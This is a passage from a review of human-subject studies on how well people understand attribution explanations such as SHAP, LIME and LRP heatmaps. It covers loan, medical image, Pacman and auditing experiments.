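Both groups rated the leave-one-out text as significantly clearer than the SHAP chart. Neither group rated the two charts significantly differently. The best test of format is the comparison between the leave-one-out text and the leave-one-out chart, because they contain the same scores. The public rated the text clearly higher than that chart, but the students did not. The researchers saw no simple way to put the SHAP scores into words, so they didn't write a text version of them.

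The ratings measure how clear an explanation seemed. To test actual understanding, Rago and colleagues asked participants to choose the correct meaning of the percentages from four descriptions. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The regression results correspond to these success rates for a typical participant:

| Participants | SHAP | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 32% | 24% |
| Medical students | 24% | 39% |

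Only the students did reliably better than guessing, and only for leave-one-out. A note above each explanation had stated its meaning in similar words, although participants answered on a new page. Yet 72% of the public and 86% of the students correctly named the most important feature for at least three of four patients. Many people can therefore identify the most important feature without knowing what the numbers measure.

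For a 65-year-old woman with a predicted risk of 31.9%, the six leave-one-out scores on display add up to about 108 percentage points, so they cannot be shares of her risk. The quiz listed this misreading, "The portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature", as one of the incorrect answers.

That answer would be closer to the truth for LRP, but LRP scores are usually shares of a logit, not of the risk. A short sentence next to the chart naming the output and the unit would address this, but judging by the quiz results, many readers would probably overlook or forget it.

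### Understanding a biased model

Kaufman and colleagues tested how well 818 people understood a biased loan model and whether they trusted it. Most of the participants were not experts in machine learning. The model used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. On test data, it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

In the first part, 438 participants each saw one of six displays from five tools, for the same set of applicants. Two of the displays were the SHAP plots. The others were LIME's bar chart with the predicted probabilities, ELI5's table with coloured rows, an Anchors rule under which the prediction almost always stays the same, and ceteris-paribus profiles, which plot how the output changes when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. The researchers used the same contribution values and feature order wherever these appeared, so the comparison is mainly between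 designs rather than attribution methods.

Participants said whether the model would approve each loan, which feature mattered most, and which features counted for or against approval. They also answered questions about the model's fairness and their trust in it. The table shows the average total scores.

| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
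| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

Readers scored much lower on comprehension with the last two displays, partly because the questions were about contributions, which these displays don't state directly. They would probably do better with a ceteris-paribus profile on a question about what would happen if the applicant worked more hours.

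People who understood the model better tended to trust it less (correlation −0.28), probably because they noticed the bias. Once the analysis accounted for perceived bias, comprehension no longer had a significant effect on trust.

Three experiments with the other participants supported this explanation:

1. Adding exact values to the ceteris-paribus profiles improved comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations. It also increased perceived bias by 0.22 and reduced trust by 0.26.
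2. Replacing the model with one that approved men and women, and younger and older people, at similar rates reduced perceived bias by 0.33 and increased trust by 0.44.
3. Making the display more complicated, without changing the biased model, reduced perceived bias by 0.27 and increased trust by 0.20. Comprehension hardly changed.

The third result is the most worrying because it means a designer can make an unfair model seem fairer just by changing the display. It also shows that trust is a bad measure of a display's quality, since a good display of a bad model should reduce trust.

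Some participants considered even the fair model discriminatory because "sex" was on the list of features, so some of the perceived bias may have come from seeing the word rather than from reading its score. Trust was 1.26 standard deviations higher when participants thought that the model would give them a loan, or that it would be right to refuse them one.

None of the displays used LRP, but the choice of LRP rule could hide a bias in a similar way. If being a woman lowers an applicant's score, a rule that ignores negative contributions may give sex no relevance, as it did with debt in the loan network. Even a careful reader of the resulting chart would then miss the bias.

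Participants also said which parts of the displays helped them most and least. Colour was the most popular, although some found it counterintuitive that red marked positive contributions, as it does in most LRP heatmaps. The baseline value was named as the least helpful element for understanding the model by 52 people and as the most helpful by 16. Readers probably learn little from the value alone, and a phrase such as "compared with an applicant who has no debt" may be more useful.

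### Heatmaps of images

Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, used actual heatmaps from LRP, Grad-CAM and LIME. They distinguish three steps in understanding a heatmap: seeing the colours clearly, grasping what they stand for, and working out what this implies about the model. To test the first step, they changed the colours but not the scores.

The 455 participants, some of whom had visual impairments, answered 16 questions about image classifiers. The heatmaps used one of three colour scales: the blue, white and red scale common in LRP displays; a similar scale called Coolwarm; or Cividis, designed for people with colour vision deficiency.

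People with visual impairments did about as well as the others but were less confident. The Cividis colour scale didn't close this gap in confidence and sometimes widened it. This may be because Cividis runs from dark blue to yellow without a neutral colour in the middle, so it is harder to see where positive scores end and negative ones begin. If so, a scale for signed LRP scores needs a clear midpoint as well as colours that everyone can distinguish.

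More surprisingly, everyone did badly, with an average accuracy of 51% despite an average confidence of 73%. Participants gave a positive answer in 70% of cases where it was correct and 67% of cases where it was wrong, so their answers had little relation to the truth. These averages combine three attribution methods and don't show how people did with LRP alone.

In the border experiment by Achtibat and colleagues, however, participants who saw only LRP heatmaps were also confident but did little better than guessing.

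People may do poorly on such tasks because they misread the heatmap, or because the heatmap doesn't contain the answer. Better colours would help only with the first problem.

One could separate the two causes by adapting the method of Schuff and colleagues to images. Participants would see heatmaps with known scores and say which of two regions has more relevance, or whether a region counts for or against the prediction. The answers are visible in the heatmap, so any errors would come from misreading it. The experiment could also vary the size of the regions. If large areas seem more important than small ones with the same total relevance, as long words do in coloured text, people will tend to overrate the background of a photograph.

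## Do the displays help people predict or check a model?

LRP heatmaps helped people predict a classifier's output slightly in one experiment and made no clear difference in another. Specialists have also used LRP to find a serious flaw in a competition-winning model, but that success doesn't show how often such inspections miss flaws.

Most of the experiments use forward simulation, in which people predict what the model will output. This is harder than reading a chart, because people have to work out a rule from the explanations and apply it to new cases.

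### Predicting an image classifier

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested LRP heatmaps on 64 people with a technical background. The network was a version of VGG-16 that detects 20 kinds of objects. For each of 14 photographs, participants predicted whether the network would report a particular object, which was a cat for seven photographs and a horse for the other seven. Each photograph came with 12 similar example images and the network's results for them, which were six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms.

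The experiment had a two-by-two design. Half of the participants saw an LRP heatmap next to every example. Within each half, some also saw a bar chart of the network's ten highest class scores. Nobody saw a heatmap of the photograph they had to make a prediction about, so the heatmaps could help only by showing people what the network generally relies on.

Participants who saw heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045, just under the usual threshold of 0.05). This is less than one more correct answer over 14 photographs. The class scores made no significant difference, and neither display made people more confident.

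The table shows the accuracy of all participants for each kind of result.

| What the network did | Photographs | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized the animal | 6 | 79.4% |
| Reported an animal that wasn't there | 4 | 46.9% |
| Missed the animal | 4 | 36.7% |

Participants predicted that the network would be correct in 67.3% of cases, but it was correct on only 42.9% of the photographs. The paper's conclusion gives slightly higher accuracies for predicting the network's errors, 49.2% for false alarms and 43.8% for misses, apparently for the participants who saw heatmaps. Both figures are still below the 50% expected from guessing, and users most need a warning when the network is wrong.

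Someone who always answered "yes" would have beaten both groups with a score of 71%, because the network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs. Participants could have suspected this from the examples, where the network reported the animal in 9 of every 12. They evidently tried to judge each photograph on its details, and the heatmaps didn't give them enough information to do that well.

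The heatmaps did change what people noticed. Participants listed features they thought the network was sensitive to. Things a heatmap can mark, such as ears, legs or the animal's outline, made up 83.9% of the features listed by people who saw heatmaps and 54.6% of those listed by people who didn't. For horses, people with heatmaps more often named the legs, tail and belly, while people without them more often named the background and colour.

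This isn't necessarily an improvement. Contrast and lighting can also affect the network, but a heatmap can't mark them because they don't belong to particular pixels. Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect that heatmaps may draw attention away from such properties. They also note that a heatmap can't mark missing evidence, so when the network missed an animal, the heatmap usually showed very little.

The propagation rule may have contributed to the weak result. The heatmaps used the alpha-beta rule with α = 2, β = 1, and Sixt and colleagues found that this rule loses much of the information from the upper layers. Alqaraawi and colleagues had chosen LRP over LIME because most people in their pilot studies preferred heatmaps that follow the contours of objects. A composite might have worked better, but the experiment tested only this rule.

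### Watching an agent play Pacman

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, added LRP heatmaps to videos. They trained three neural networks, called agents, to play Pacman. One agent played for points as usual, one got rewards only for eating power pills, and one got an extra penalty whenever a ghost caught it. The 133 participants, recruited online, watched short clips of each agent.

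Participants saw either moments picked at random from the agent's games or moments that an algorithm had selected because the choice of action mattered a lot. The algorithm measured this by the gap between the agent's estimates for its best and second-best actions. In each group, half of the participants also saw a heatmap, shown as green highlighting on the video.

Participants earned or lost points for the objects they named as mattering most to each agent. They also chose the better player from each pair of agents, where guessing would be right half the time.

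| Clips | Object score, no heatmap | Object score, heatmap | Better player, no heatmap | Better player, heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 1.50 | 0.73 | 54% | 65% |
| Selected moments | 2.50 | 2.55 | 70% | 71% |

Choosing which moments to show helped much more than adding heatmaps, which had no significant benefit in any of the four comparisons. With random moments, the heatmaps may have made people worse at naming the important objects. The researchers tested only for an improvement, so they don't report whether this drop was significant.

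The heatmaps showed one hint of a benefit. After seeing the selected moments, people described the agents' strategies in their own words, and those with heatmaps scored 2.13, compared with 1.50 for those without (p = 0.088). The heatmap groups more often noticed that the agents mainly relied on the area around Pacman.

Many participants seem to have ignored the heatmaps. Fewer than one in three of their justifications for the strategy task mentioned the highlighting, and even fewer did for the agent comparison. In pilot studies, some people misread highlighting in many places as a sign of a good agent that considers a lot of information, when the agent hadn't yet learned what was important. People who had studied AI seemed to benefit more from the heatmaps when comparing agents, but there were only four or five of them in each group.

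Static images are easier to study than a moving overlay, so these results may understate how useful heatmaps can be. However, Huber and colleagues cite two other studies that asked people to predict a game-playing agent's next action, and neither found a clear advantage for heatmaps.

### Heatmaps compared with altered X-rays

*GANterfactual* (2022) compares heatmaps with counterfactual images, which show a change to the input that would change the model's decision. The 118 participants, only eight of whom had experience in health care, predicted whether a network would diagnose pneumonia in each of 12 chest X-rays. The network misdiagnosed half of them. Each participant saw one kind of explanation: an LRP heatmap, a LIME heatmap, or a copy of the X-ray that another network had altered to reverse the diagnosis.

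People who saw the altered X-rays predicted the diagnosis better than people who saw either heatmap. The difference was about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind. They were also better at describing which features the network detected.

Pneumonia shows up in an X-ray as cloudiness in the lungs. The altered image shows the lungs cloudier or clearer, so people can see that cloudiness matters. A heatmap marks much the same area whether the lungs are cloudy or clear, and participants who saw heatmaps often wrote about the spine, heart or abdomen instead.

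But the comparison isn't entirely fair to the heatmaps. If the altered X-ray has clearer lungs than the original, the network must have diagnosed pneumonia in the original, so people could largely infer the diagnosis from the picture. The LRP heatmaps contained much less information about the diagnosis. They were computed with α = 1, β = 0 in the convolutional layers, which produces heatmaps that hardly depend on the class, and they left out negative scores because those had confused people in a pilot study.

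The experiment is good evidence that a heatmap is the wrong display when the relevant feature is a texture. It doesn't show whether an LRP heatmap is better than no explanation, because every participant got one.

Trust was a poor guide to how well people predicted the network's diagnoses. The LIME group trusted the network about as much as the group with altered X-rays did, but its predictions were much less accurate.

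### How accurate do the scores have to be?

When people fail to predict what a real network will do, the problem may lie with the scores or with the readers. To avoid this ambiguity, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented both the AI and its explanations in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, so they knew exactly how accurate each explanation was.

Their 200 participants looked at irregular curves and predicted whether a supposed AI would put each one in class A or class B. Every curve in class A contained a particular peak, and every curve in class B contained a valley. The peak or valley took up 15% of the curve's length, at a random position, and random bumps of similar size made it hard to spot. A heatmap marked the part of the curve that the AI had supposedly used, but people still had to look at the shape underneath to tell the class.

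Participants practised on 20 curves and learned the AI's answer after each one. They then predicted its answers for 20 more curves without feedback. For one group, the heatmap was centred on the right part of the curve. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right part. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike, and participants could not check them.

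| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Participants who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% correctness than at 100% or 85%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, because the results are compatible with anything from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7. The researchers found no further drop between 70% and 55%, and could rule out a drop of 10 points or more.

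Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% correctness, below which further errors make little difference. That may be right, but people would score about 50% by guessing, so a group that averaged 54.4% could not have scored much lower. On an easier task, scores might decline steadily as correctness falls.

The averages don't show how much participants differed. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, while many of the others did little better than guessing. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Errors in the heatmaps therefore mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the task, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

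Good predictions didn't always mean that someone had understood the rule. Of the 23 successful participants, 12 correctly described the peaks and valleys, 9 described a different pattern, such as the overall trend of the curve, and 2 described none. Some of the other 11 may have learned to recognize the right shapes without being able to describe them. Across all four groups, 23 people mentioned the areas highlighted in the heatmap but nothing about the curve itself.

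People also couldn't tell when the heatmaps weren't helping them. When the heatmaps were 55% correct, 37% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% when the heatmaps were fully correct. Their ratings were related to their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, and then only weakly to moderately.

These results can't show how accurate LRP would have to be, because no one knows where real methods fall on this scale. Correctness here means how much a single marked region overlaps with the right one, but a real method can also go wrong in other ways, such as by scattering relevance over the whole input or giving it the wrong sign. The experiment does show that a method can be perfectly faithful and still leave more than half of its readers unable to predict the model well.

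Studies of real methods on images have found broadly similar results. Baer and colleagues report that Colin and colleagues also used forward simulation and found no clear link between a method's faithfulness scores and how well people predicted the model's output.

### Random scores as a placebo

An explanation can appear to help just because people do fairly well without it. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, controlled for this by using a bar chart of random scores as a placebo.

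In one study, 796 online workers saw explanations of two models that predict the price of Airbnb listings and had to choose the model that would be more accurate in practice. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The test used New York listings, so the New York model was the right choice. Each worker made ten choices.

The charts all had the same design, but depending on the group, they showed SHAP scores, random scores, or the importance of features in one of two linear models, ridge and lasso regression. Some participants saw models with 19 numerical features. Others saw models with eight additional features, six of which were categories represented with zeros and ones.

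| Scores in the chart | 19 features | With eight more features | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

People shown SHAP scores reached 69.5%, almost 20 percentage points above guessing. People shown random scores as a placebo reached 60.2% on the same models, so the SHAP scores themselves probably account for only about half of the gain. With the original 19 features, SHAP was just 3 points better than the placebo. Ridge regression explanations did worse than the placebo when the models had more features.

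Dinu and colleagues suggest that random scores seemed to work because people may have chosen the model with the smaller prediction error. The display showed each model's error for the listing, although the instructions told people not to rely on it. Choosing the model with the smaller error would have been right in 5 of the 10 cases with 19 features and 6 of the 10 with more, which almost exactly matches the placebo results of 49.5% and 60.2%.

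A similar control matters when researchers measure trust. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to identify deceptive reviews with a model's help. Highlighting words increased their trust in the model's predictions, even when the words were chosen at random.

People do better when the explanation contains the answer to the question they are asked. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) tested several explanations on counterfactual questions, about what a model would do if the input were different. LIME suits these questions because its formula describes how the model behaves for inputs similar to the original.

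Twenty online workers given LIME explanations answered 69.4% of the questions correctly (±12.4 points), more than people given other explanations. A simulated user, a program that learned to answer from the same explanations, scored over 90%. The explanations therefore contained the information needed, but the researchers believe that only some of the people learned to use it.

### Clinical decisions

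Explanations used in a hospital should lead to better decisions, but many studies test something easier to measure. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) reviews 31 evaluations of systems that support clinical decisions. Most used SHAP or Grad-CAM, and the evaluations typically had few participants.

Clinicians often like SHAP charts. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular professionals praised the bars and colours for giving a quick overview, although several needed the axis and units explained. Many approved of the scores because these fitted their clinical experience. One said of the most important input, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance".

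A match between the chart and a clinician's expectations is weak evidence that the model is right about a particular patient. The model can rely on the expected blood test and still be wrong, and the clinician may be less likely to check further after seeing the match.

Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, found that healthcare providers gave a clinical system's advice more weight when the system explained it than when it did not. This improves decisions if the advice is right but makes them worse if it is wrong, so an experiment testing whether explanations help needs to include both kinds of advice and measure the decisions themselves.

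In a recent *Nature Medicine* study reported by DHInsights (2026), primary care physicians and people without medical training diagnosed skin lesions from images with several kinds of AI support, including a prediction alone and text explanations from a language model. In some situations, adding an explanation did more harm than good, possibly because the explanations were too persuasive. A convincing attribution chart could have the same effect, though the study isn't direct evidence about such charts.

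### Looking for unknown flaws

Engineers and auditors use attribution differently from the people in these experiments. They can inspect many predictions, and they want to know whether the model has learned something it shouldn't have.

In the best-known success, Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to examine an image classifier that had won a competition, and found that it recognized horses by a copyright tag in the photographs. Samek and colleagues compare such models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but picked the right answers by watching the questioner's body language. An ordinary accuracy test can't reveal this flaw if the test photographs have the same tag.

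LRP can also show how a model's behavior develops during training. Samek and colleagues mention a network that learned to play the video game Breakout. Its depth and the amount of past play it stored strongly affected how well it learned to focus on the ball and paddle.

The copyright tag shows that an inspection can find a flaw that nobody planted, but not how often inspections succeed. Auditors who miss a flaw usually have nothing to report. The tag was also easy to spot, because it takes up a small, distinct part of the picture and obviously has nothing to do with horses. If the classifier had relied on the lighting or sharpness of the whole photograph, the heatmaps might have highlighted the horse and looked sensible.

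Experiments with planted flaws are often easier still. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe one in which Ribeiro and colleagues, the developers of LIME, trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Participants trusted the classifier less after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow. In the border experiment by Achtibat and colleagues, participants even knew which flaw to look for.

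An auditor also has to look at the right pictures. If only a small fraction of the horse photographs have a tag, someone who checks twenty heatmaps may never see a tagged photograph. Alqaraawi and colleagues found very little research on which examples people should inspect. The Pacman experiment suggests that the choice of examples can matter more than whether they come with heatmaps.

False alarms are a problem too. The LRP heatmaps in *Feature salience* could mislead an auditor because they highlighted watermarks even for networks trained on data without them.

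A realistic test would give auditors a mix of flawed and sound models, without telling them what the flaws are, and count missed flaws and false alarms. Some auditors should work without heatmaps, because looking through a model's mistakes may be enough to find many flaws.

An auditor could test whether the classifier uses the copyright tag by pasting the tag onto pictures of cars and masking it in pictures of horses.
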